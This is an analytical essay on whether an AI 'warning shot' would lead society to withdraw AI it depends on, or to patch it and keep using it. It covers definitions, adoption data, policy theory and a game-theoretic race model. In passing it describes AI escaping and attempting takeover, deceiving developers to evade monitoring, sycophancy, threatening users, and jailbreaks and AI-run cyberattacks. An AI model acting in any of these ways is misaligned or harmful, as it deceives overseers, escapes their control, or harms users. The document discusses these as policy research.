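# Whether a warning shot could trigger withdrawal of AI that society depends on

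## What counts as a warning shot, and what it would mean to withdraw AI

In writing about the dangers of AI, a warning shot is a visible AI failure or near-catastrophe that falls short of irreversible disaster and could change what people do about AI. Many people who worry about advanced AI doubt that governments will act on argument alone, and some hope for an event that would make the danger plain. But people already rely on AI in ordinary work, so after a serious failure they would have to decide whether to switch it off or repair it. Some writers expect a disaster to force AI out of use, some expect people to repair it and keep using it, and others think the outcome depends on how widely AI has been adopted by then.

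### Three definitions and one blackout

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, part of an online guide to AI safety, traces the term's use in the field to a 2019 essay by researcher Paul Christiano. The term has since taken on two senses. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that raises concern, even an AI's failed and harmless attempt to break out of its safeguards. In the narrow sense, only something like mass death qualifies. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page, *Warning shot*, uses the narrow sense and defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse) by making people worry about later catastrophes. The page uses a separate term, "warning sign", for events of any scale that raise concern, which can include even the publication of a very persuasive book.

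Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, gave a plainer definition in 2022, in the comments under a blog post titled *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. By this definition, a warning shot is an event in which people perceive AI to have caused "a very large amount of destruction", whether or not it actually did. Bensinger rejected a more demanding definition in the same thread, partly because an event that must meet more conditions is less likely to happen.

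Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, had already proposed a more demanding definition, based on an event's effect on people's beliefs. The event has to leave a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as officials and AI researchers, more worried about existential risk from AI. "Substantial" meant that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive change their minds. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea. Kokotajlo thought such cases unlikely, since few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably bide its time. One reply objected that the definition was too strict, and that even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot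 for pandemics. The same commenter expected many smaller shocks, such as AI employees that embezzle funds and AI assistants that threaten their users.

In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal (2024) defined a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. They were not hopeful, and cited a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which even proof that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the probability of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%.

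A hypothetical case shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose an AI system that balances the electricity supply of several states cuts off the wrong substations. Eight million people lose power for four days, six hundred die, and every news outlet blames the AI. The blackout is a warning shot on Bensinger's definition. Now suppose pollsters question the researchers and officials who had dismissed existential risk, and only a fifth have changed their minds. The rest reply that bad software has killed people before. The blackout is then not a warning shot on Kokotajlo's definition. Finally, suppose 55% of legislators, under pressure from furious voters, say they want to stop AI development. The blackout is then a convincing warning shot in the 2024 sense, even though most of the sceptics have not changed their minds. None of these classifications depends on whether the grid operator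 scraps the software or restarts it within days.

Lawmakers mostly define incidents by harm, so their definitions don't depend on public opinion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the official definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one where an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The blackout would qualify on its deaths alone, but a near miss would not. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), also covers some events that harm no one. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens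 outside a test designed to provoke it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but legislators later replaced it with California's definition.

A deeper objection to the whole idea comes from the essayist Gwern, who wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). A failure that alarms one person looks to another like a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. This objection is most damaging to definitions based on effects. If only events that turn policymakers against AI count as warning shots, then warning shots turn policymakers against AI by definition, and failures that people shrugged off are never counted. Anyone studying what people do after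 a warning shot needs a definition that doesn't assume the response. "A visible failure that could change what people do" is vaguer than Bensinger's version, but it includes failures that people ignored as well as those they acted on. It also includes events far smaller than the blackout, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The response to an event depends heavily on two further judgments, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) calls attribution and backlash and includes among its criteria for a successful warning shot. Attribution is the judgment that AI caused the event, whether or not it actually did, as in Bensinger's definition. After the blackout, the utility might blame ice on the power lines, and a divided inquiry might never settle the cause. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* treats such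 confusion as the normal case, since a powerful industry may suppress the true cause, or a sceptical public may not believe it. Backlash is hostility to AI after the event, as opposed to demand for more or better AI. Attribution can occur without backlash, because a public that fully accepts that the AI failed may simply want a better one.

### From a patch to a ban

The people in charge of the grid would have a range of responses open to them. In rising order of severity:

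1. **Patch.** Engineers fix the fault, and the software is back at work within hours or days.
2. **Restrict a capability.** The software still forecasts demand, but a human must approve any order to cut off a substation.
3. **Suspend the model.** The utility takes the software out of use until a fixed date, or until it meets a stated condition, such as passing an outside audit.
4. **Withdraw the model.** The utility takes it out of use with no date of return. Other utilities keep theirs.
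5. **Withdraw a class of systems.** Every grid operator takes AI of this kind out of use, whoever made it.
6. **Ban.** The law forbids AI control of power grids, including by systems that nobody has built yet, and punishes operators who try it.

Restricting a capability leaves the system in use, so it counts as patching in the wider sense. Suspension and withdrawal are harder to tell apart because they look the same when the software is first shut off. They differ in whether anyone has set terms for its return. A suspension can become a withdrawal if nobody meets the terms, and an operator can reverse a withdrawal a month later. Headlines about a company "pulling" an AI product are therefore weak evidence of withdrawal until some time has passed.

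The order reflects how much each response rules out, which need not match how much harm it does. Withdrawing one model that a hundred million people use could do far more harm than banning a kind of system that hardly anyone has bought.

### Why a development halt is a different response

A development halt stops the training or release of new AI while existing systems keep running, so it is a different kind of measure from the six steps of withdrawal. A company that runs its customer service on this year's model loses nothing on the day a halt begins. The immediate losers are AI developers, their investors, and anyone who would have gained from next year's model. Withdrawal takes away something people already have, so its opponents will include users.

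Withdrawing AI already in use and limiting the development of new AI can happen separately. A grid operator could scrap its software while every AI laboratory carried on training. Conversely, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty among the NATO members and China that would cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. Existing models could still run under such a cap. Finke notes that progress would not stop altogether either, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

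Much of the argument about warning shots concerns only AI development. The 2022 post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts "a near shutdown of AI research" if the media could blame a big technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths. Its main precedent is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which, the post argues, regulation made new American reactors too expensive to build. Both the prediction and the precedent are about building new systems, so they offer little evidence about whether a hospital or a bank would give up a system it was already using. The 2024 definition has the same limit, since a policymaker can want to stop AI development and still use a chatbot every day.

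The terminology adds to the confusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), uses "Halt" for a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier AI, so supporting a "Halt" in this sense means supporting much more than a pause in training. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make such a moratorium possible.

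A strict enough halt could lead to withdrawal, because it would forbid the retraining that engineers sometimes need to do to repair a model. An operator with a faulty model would then have to choose between running it as it is and withdrawing it.

### Dependence is what remains after the fallback

How painful a withdrawal would be depends on the fallback: the older model, rival product or manual process that can take over. Dependence is the loss that people would still suffer after using it. Put roughly,

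dependence = value of the system's work − value of the best fallback's work + cost of switching

A call centre might resolve 1,000 queries a day with one company's AI model, 950 with a rival's, and 300 with only its remaining human staff. If a regulator withdraws the first model, the centre loses 50 queries a day, plus the disruption of switching. If the regulator withdraws all such models, the centre loses 700 a day. A business can therefore depend heavily on AI but very little on any one model. More severe responses cause greater losses because they remove fallbacks along with the system that failed.

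Fallbacks also weaken over time, because the figure of 300 depends on the centre having kept some staff who know the work, and it falls as they leave. Switching to a rival's model may also fail if the two companies built their models in similar ways, since both may have the same fault.

### How widely people use AI

Surveys measure AI use, which is much easier to count than dependence on AI. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six rounds up to early October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was 21% to 24%, depending on size. Most firms are small, so the overall rate must be close to that. The overall rate has been rising, and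 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026.

Comparisons with earlier years can easily mislead. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions", a much broader category. The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms were weighted by employment.

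Other measures are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports 55.9% for that month, based on businesses in the payments company Ramp's transaction data. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked at organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue. The Census sample is nationally representative, so it is the better guide to the typical American firm.

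Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts work use among the wider public at a similar level, with about 41% of individuals using generative AI for their jobs in November 2025.

These figures show that a withdrawal would affect many people, but the best evidence suggests that their use of AI is shallow, so losing it might not hurt them much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of their firms, yet the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms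 over the previous three years. A firm that has gained nothing measurable from AI should be able to give it up without measurable loss. Similarly, Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees whose organisations had adopted AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

This evidence has limits. The executives were surveyed by early 2026 about the previous three years, and they expected larger effects over the next three, including an average productivity gain of 1.4%. Averages also hide where dependence is likely to be greatest. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance used AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in seven other industries. A firm that doesn't use AI may still buy its software or payment processing from one that does. Hours of use are also a poor measure of what would be lost if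 AI were withdrawn. An office that drafts emails with a chatbot all day could go back to typing them, while a grid operator whose AI acts for a few seconds each night may have nobody left who can do the job by hand.

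## The view that a disaster would force AI out of use

Some people think a bad enough disaster would force AI out of use, whatever the loss to users, because the public would be too angry to let it continue. The 2022 post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, published under the name lc on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues for a version of this view. lc argues that if a company's product killed millions, the public would have a culprit, and that the large technology firms are already unpopular. A pandemic, by contrast, is a natural event with no obvious villain. lc was responding to the cynical argument that governments would neglect AI after a disaster, just as they still neglect pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions.

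### A disaster with someone to blame

The argument holds only if four things are true. People must agree that AI caused the disaster. They must be able to name the company responsible. Politicians must see an advantage in condemning it. The response must place heavy burdens on the whole industry, including firms that did nothing wrong.

A comment defending the post describes how this might happen. A large technology company releases an AI agent that is passable at war games but can't do creative research. Customers put it into household devices, critical infrastructure and military equipment. A group of the agents then openly turns on people and kills a great many. Everyone knows who sold the product. Politicians compete to condemn the disaster most visibly and argue over which party saw it coming. The company closes its AI research, and Congress creates an oversight body like the Food and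 Drug Administration, which approves new medicines.

Psychologists have found some support for the contrast with pandemics. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people judged the same harm, such as a given number of dead birds, more severely when humans had caused it than when nature had.

People also seem inclined to blame an AI's maker more than the AI itself. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 513 people read about risky decisions by a human, an AI or a corporation. When the decision ended in harm, readers blamed the AI least. This fits lc's argument, since Congress can punish a company.

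Agreement on the cause is less certain. One commenter on lc's post imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the control systems, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, the evidence points fairly convincingly to an AI, but some experts still disagree and the story has left the news. Nobody knows which AI it was, so there is no company to condemn.

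Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) responded that no preparation would save the companies from being broken up once Americans associated AI with collapsing infrastructure. That may be right, but new owners could keep running a broken-up company's models.

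The experiments again give lc some support on costs to the whole industry. Manoli and colleagues asked people to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. In a second experiment, which named the assistant and asked about AIs or humans in general, the bad opinion spread to all AIs but not to all humans. However, the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a short story, and people who think worse of all AIs may still keep using them.

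Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, explain how an accident can cost an industry far more than the direct damage. News media, campaigners, officials and friends can strengthen or weaken the alarm as they pass on information about the accident. The costs often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people can assign blame and think the authorities have the risk under control. Three Mile Island, which probably killed nobody, is their main example.

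### A forecast for a million deaths

Another LessWrong commenter considered an immediate and graphic disaster in or near the developed world, with at least a million deaths and no doubt that AI was to blame. The commenter gave a probability above 75% that nearly all seriously dangerous AI activity would stop for at least a month, and above 50% that it would stop for at least a year, but admitted to not knowing enough to give meaningful probabilities. The person who had asked for predictions expected that not all the known AI labs would stop for even a month.

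Their disagreement was about panic. The forecaster accepted that the labs could ignore 200 experts who blamed the disaster on AI and called for a halt, but thought a frightened public would make leaders want drastic measures and let them enforce them. To test whether blame was clear enough, the forecaster proposed that the leaders of the countries with major labs, including the United States and China, each say publicly that an AI had caused the catastrophe. That is a demanding condition, and the forecaster thought it very unlikely that such a disaster would happen within 30 years and leave both parties to the disagreement alive to settle a bet.

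The forecast comes closer to describing withdrawal than lc's post does. The dangerous activity the commenter had in mind was training and running models near the limit of available computing power, and one suggested rule was never to "train or run" any model above a certain size. If a government applied that rule to commercial services, the largest models would go out of use while smaller ones kept working. But a stop that is expected to end after a month or a year is a suspension rather than a withdrawal.

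### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have a well-developed account of how disasters change policy, and it supports part of lc's argument. It comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently. The first is problems that people want the government to solve. The second is policy proposals, which experts and officials develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The third is politics itself, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and a proposal that had made no progress can become law.

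A focusing event is a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition. A four-day blackout caused by AI would meet it, but a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud would not. According to DeLeo and colleagues, COVID-19 does not meet it either, which gives lc another reason to reject the comparison with pandemics.

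The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. American school shootings get enormous attention too, but they rarely change the law. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how people blamed guns, video games, music and lax parenting after the Columbine shooting in 1999. Congress mostly funded school security and toughened penalties, which were among the few measures it had both the power and the votes to pass.

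When a disaster does lead to new laws, legislators tend to use existing proposals. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments draft treaties and agree on "red lines" for AI now, so that they can adopt them quickly in a crisis. It argues that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked partly because the regulators and legal frameworks already existed.

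After a warning shot, there is little time to get a proposal heard. *The AI Safety community*, a LessWrong post about preparing for such an event, argues from research on news coverage that the leading media largely determine within 48 to 72 hours whether the event is seen as one bad model or a problem with AI development in general. After that, as Birkland points out, defenders of the status quo can delay until the alarm fades and people notice what the proposed measures would cost.

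AI companies are well placed to shape the political response to a disaster. Signé cites research that calls the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs", because they can draw attention to the problems they prefer, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. lc's description of them as easy targets is therefore only half right, since politicians can denounce a company on television and then pass a bill that its lobbyists helped to write. Even the commenter defending lc's post expects lobbyists to draft the new laws.

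### From curbs on research to withdrawal

Even if everything in lc's argument holds, the result would mostly be limits on research and new products, including very heavy regulation of any new organisation that tries to build similar AI. Even in the story about household devices and military equipment, where a product already on sale kills people, lc predicts that the company would close its research and a new regulator would appear. Someone would presumably switch off the agents that were killing people, but lc leaves open whether other companies' agents would stay in use.

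Two comments under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* help explain why research is the easier target. According to one, a law limiting growth is easier to pass than one that spends public money, because the loss is less obvious. According to the other, the public's tolerance for a safety measure may depend on whether it burdens most people or only companies. Stopping next year's model is easier on both counts than withdrawing this year's, because current users would notice the loss the same morning, while the policy window was still open, with little need for the delay that Birkland describes.

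Anger over a disaster caused by AI would lead to the system's withdrawal only if people also believed that engineers could not repair it, or that nobody could trust the repair. To withdraw a whole class of systems, they would also have to believe that rival products shared the fault. The experiments on blame suggest that the public might assume this quite readily, but a hospital or a bank would want better evidence before giving up a product that worked.

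Someone would also need to have a withdrawal plan ready. A cap on the computing power used for training would not be enough, but MIRI's proposed global halt would, since it also covers deployment. Some people who worry about AI fear that a hurried government would instead restrict deployment severely while letting training continue at full speed. A disaster could then lead to withdrawal without a halt to development. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* uses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940, to make a similar point about badly chosen responses.

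Organisations might withdraw AI without legislation. Kasperson and colleagues list higher liability and insurance costs among the after-effects of an alarming accident, and these costs fall on organisations that already use the technology. For example, a hospital might save $2 million a year by having an AI model read scans that it would otherwise send to outside radiologists. If its insurer asked for another $3 million a year to cover AI errors after a disaster elsewhere, the hospital would have good reason to stop using the model, even if the model had never made a serious mistake. If the insurer asked for only $1 million, the hospital would probably keep it.

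This seems to be the strongest form of the view, because it doesn't require voters to stay angry or Congress to agree. Thousands of operators could give up AI separately, each for its own financial reasons. But by the same reasoning, those with good fallbacks would do so first, and they would return once premiums came down. An operator with no workable fallback would pay the higher premium or press the government to cover the risk.

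### Small disasters

lc did not expect a disaster on this scale, on the grounds that a misaligned AI able to kill millions could probably kill everyone. A commenter under the post raised a more practical difficulty. This commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation and international agreements, but thought that small disasters, caused by weaker AIs, were more likely to happen and would not have the same effect.

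But small disasters may add up. DeLeo and colleagues report research showing that a single event usually fails to open a policy window, and that windows open as people accumulate experience of the problem. Kingdon had noticed something similar. A second accident soon after the first can make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. Birkland's example is the anthrax attacks, which came within weeks of September 11 and made both events more unsettling. A run of AI failures at banks, hospitals and power companies within a few months might therefore do more than one larger failure.

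The number of deaths may also matter less than the commenters assumed. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, collected 108 accidents and reports of danger, nearly all from North America between 1976 and 1987. University students read a short summary of each and rated how they would respond, for example by getting involved politically. The number of casualties correlated little with their answers. They said they would respond more strongly when managers seemed incompetent and when the event suggested more danger to come. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but these results suggest that an AI failure with few victims could still provoke a strong reaction.

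A series of failures could also have the opposite effect. Birkland suggests that events may stop working as focusing events when they become frequent enough, because people get used to them. Small failures also give companies repeated chances to look competent. Burns and colleagues included one serious hazard that the people responsible had voluntarily tried to correct, and it was in the lowest 5% of the hazards studied for perceived incompetence. An AI company that admits each fault and repairs it promptly might never face the accumulated anger that this reply relies on.

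## The view that AI would be patched and kept

Some writers expect that people would normally respond to an AI failure, even a serious one, by promptly fixing the AI or asking for better AI, and would keep using it. Most of these writers are not defending the AI industry. Several want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, and they are warning their allies not to count on a disaster to bring that about.

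### Why a survivable disaster points towards better AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's online supplement, argues that a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not make clumsy mistakes and leave people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and when a weak AI fails, its makers can argue that a stronger one would have done better.

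The supplement's example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so governments must let them hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist first had to "jailbreak" the AI (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), the companies might add that the trick worked only because the AI wasn't intelligent enough.

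Many people who worry about AI, including lc, accept the first half of this argument. The second half is a guess about whether the public would believe the companies, and it may be too cynical, according to the supplement itself. A promise of better AI also doesn't settle what customers should do with the faulty model until its successor arrives. They might well withdraw it, but if they then bought the successor, they would still be using the same class of systems.

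### Repairs without a diagnosis

After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and changed the spacecraft. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, AI companies can't trace and fix faults this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The supplement's example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

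The supplement presents this as a reason to distrust the repairs. This also helps explain why companies would choose them. Retraining lets a company improve a model's behaviour without waiting to find the cause of a fault, and most users will never see the fault again. People who judge AI by its results may find that good enough.

Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* describes how repeated patching can reduce public concern. A near miss can alarm people, or it can convince them that the danger was exaggerated because nothing bad happened. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and turned them into memes and songs. Microsoft kept adjusting the chatbot, and similar behaviour from later models no longer seemed new. Gwern compares this with "normalization of deviance",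 in which an organisation gets used to faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial explosions often find a long series of such faults.

*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that alarms tend to come too early. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person speaks first, when the technology is still weak, and other people rightly dismiss the claim. This makes it easy for them to dismiss the same claim later about a much stronger system.

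This seems at odds with the research on focusing events, in which repeated accidents can build pressure to act. The two may differ because nearly all of Gwern's examples, and the supplement's, are failures that hurt nobody. People may stop paying attention to harmless faults and still become angrier with each harmful one. If so, early near misses would help companies keep their models in use, but would help much less once people start to die.

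### Soares on governments

Soares had already made a different argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted as So8res (2022). Soares had urged colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and concluded that if governments would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19, they were unlikely to manage the harder task of restraining AI. Few people have a stake in that research, while the economic forces behind AI are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.

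Soares considered two replies and was not persuaded by the first, that AI might need only modest help from governments. The second was that today's safety-minded advisers are young and will have more influence when they are senior. Soares had some sympathy for this, but thought its supporters needed to explain why sensible advice would be so much more influential in 2041 than it was in 2021.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He suggested perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Another commenter cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a success at a harder task, since many more governments had reason to want the bomb than to want dangerous viruses.

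A third commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". This supports Soares's side on withdrawal, because a system in daily use, unlike a new kind of AI, already has many users who want to keep it and know what they would lose.

Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, replied that they had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. They hoped that AI companies would take the danger more seriously. A company can withdraw its own model without waiting for a new law, but the change the two researchers had in mind was more work on making AI safe. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, gave about an 80% chance that a warning shot would lead developers to put more resources into safety and advance more cautiously, and someone else offered to bet against it. Even if Larsen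 was right, more safety research would mean better patches, and the companies could keep selling their models in the meantime.

### Eight criteria and a cyberattack

A 2026 LessWrong post lists eight criteria, including attribution and backlash, that an event must meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence. One of the cases it examines is an attack in which hackers use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water.

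| Criterion | What it requires | How the attack measures up |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen. | Hackers have attacked power grids and a fuel pipeline without AI, and AI agents make attacks easier. |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act. | Probably met, since hackers already use AI agents to do much of their work. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. | Met fairly easily, because people notice when essential services stop. |
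| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment. | Uncertain, because attacks may grow worse gradually while people get used to them. |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people thought plausible. | Difficult, since experts and films have predicted such attacks for years. The harm, or the AI's skill, would have to be surprising. |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it. | Likely, since hackers will almost certainly use AI, and the speed of their work can reveal it. |
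| Backlash | People become hostile to further AI development. | Doubtful, because they may want AI for defence. |
| Response availability | A workable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters. | Not assessed, because it depends mostly on preparation and not on the event. |

An attack's technical severity is a poor predictor of how the public reacts. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but had little lasting effect on public opinion outside Ukraine.

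Backlash is the main obstacle to keeping AI in use after a warning shot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published after hackers misused its AI model, Claude, asks why the company should keep developing and releasing models that people can use in this way. It answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Anthropic's investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the attack.

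Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an obvious interest in the view that AI would be patched and kept, but the argument is serious. Suppose hackers use AI to shut down a city's water supply, and the government responds by ordering water companies to give up AI. The order wouldn't stop the hackers, who may be using a model that anyone can download, but the water companies would lose their best means of finding weaknesses and spotting intruders. Such an attack can make its victims more dependent on AI, because AI's defensive work becomes more valuable while the human analysts who would replace it are no better than before.

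The backlash against AI would be even weaker if another government carried out the attack during a wider conflict. People would direct most of their anger at that government, and AI policy would seem a minor matter.

But the LessWrong post accepts that the defence argument may fail if severe attacks continue, because people would begin to suspect that AI defences don't work. The argument also applies only to AI that defends something. A water company that needs AI to detect intruders can still give up the chatbot that answers questions about bills. Nor does the argument cover accidents. When a utility's own software blacks out several states, there is no attacker to defend against, so the utility would need some other reason to believe that more AI is the answer.

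### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would not slow a race to build advanced AI. In its model, two players, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

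The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it produces a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. The follower gets a share of the prize, S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both contain the same term for the disaster, −(1 − π)D, because it harms the follower as much as the leader. To decide whether to go first, a player compares the two payoffs, and the term disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

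advantage of going first = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A player is indifferent when this equals zero, so going first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). The cost of the disaster does not affect the decision.

For example, suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 20, the investment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, the leader's expected loss is 14 and the follower's is 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If a warning shot convinces them that they would each lose 300 in a disaster, the leader's expected loss rises to 54 and the follower's to 60, so leading is still better by 6.

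Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example, this range runs from 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning shot and from 12.5 to 87.5 after it. The players become no more cautious, and they now accept much worse gambles.

A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. Going first then has a second benefit, because it replaces the rival's riskier AGI with a safer one. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium", and it equals the harm from a disaster (D) multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In this example, the total advantage of going first is 11 when D is 100 and 21 when D is 300. The worse a player expects a disaster to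 be, the more reason it has to hurry, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival.

Tan treats a warning shot mainly as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but it could also change beliefs about how likely one is. If a player's own AI caused the warning shot, that player might lower its estimate of its own safety to 70% while still putting its rival's at 75%. With a disaster costing 300, following would then beat leading by 11. Some warning shots could therefore change the race in this model, depending largely on whose AI failed and whether its maker accepts that it was unsafe.

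### Liability rules that would change the result

The disaster drops out of the decision because both players suffer it equally. A penalty that only the leader pays does not drop out. Tan adds one to the leader's payoff, and the prize at which going first becomes worthwhile rises to:

(I + (1 − π) × penalty) / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the original example, where each player would lose 100 in a disaster, any penalty above 30 makes leading worse than following. To make the players as cautious as a planner who cared about both of them, the penalty must be twice each player's loss, or 200. Neither would then go first unless the prize were worth at least 62.5, enough to cover both players' expected losses.

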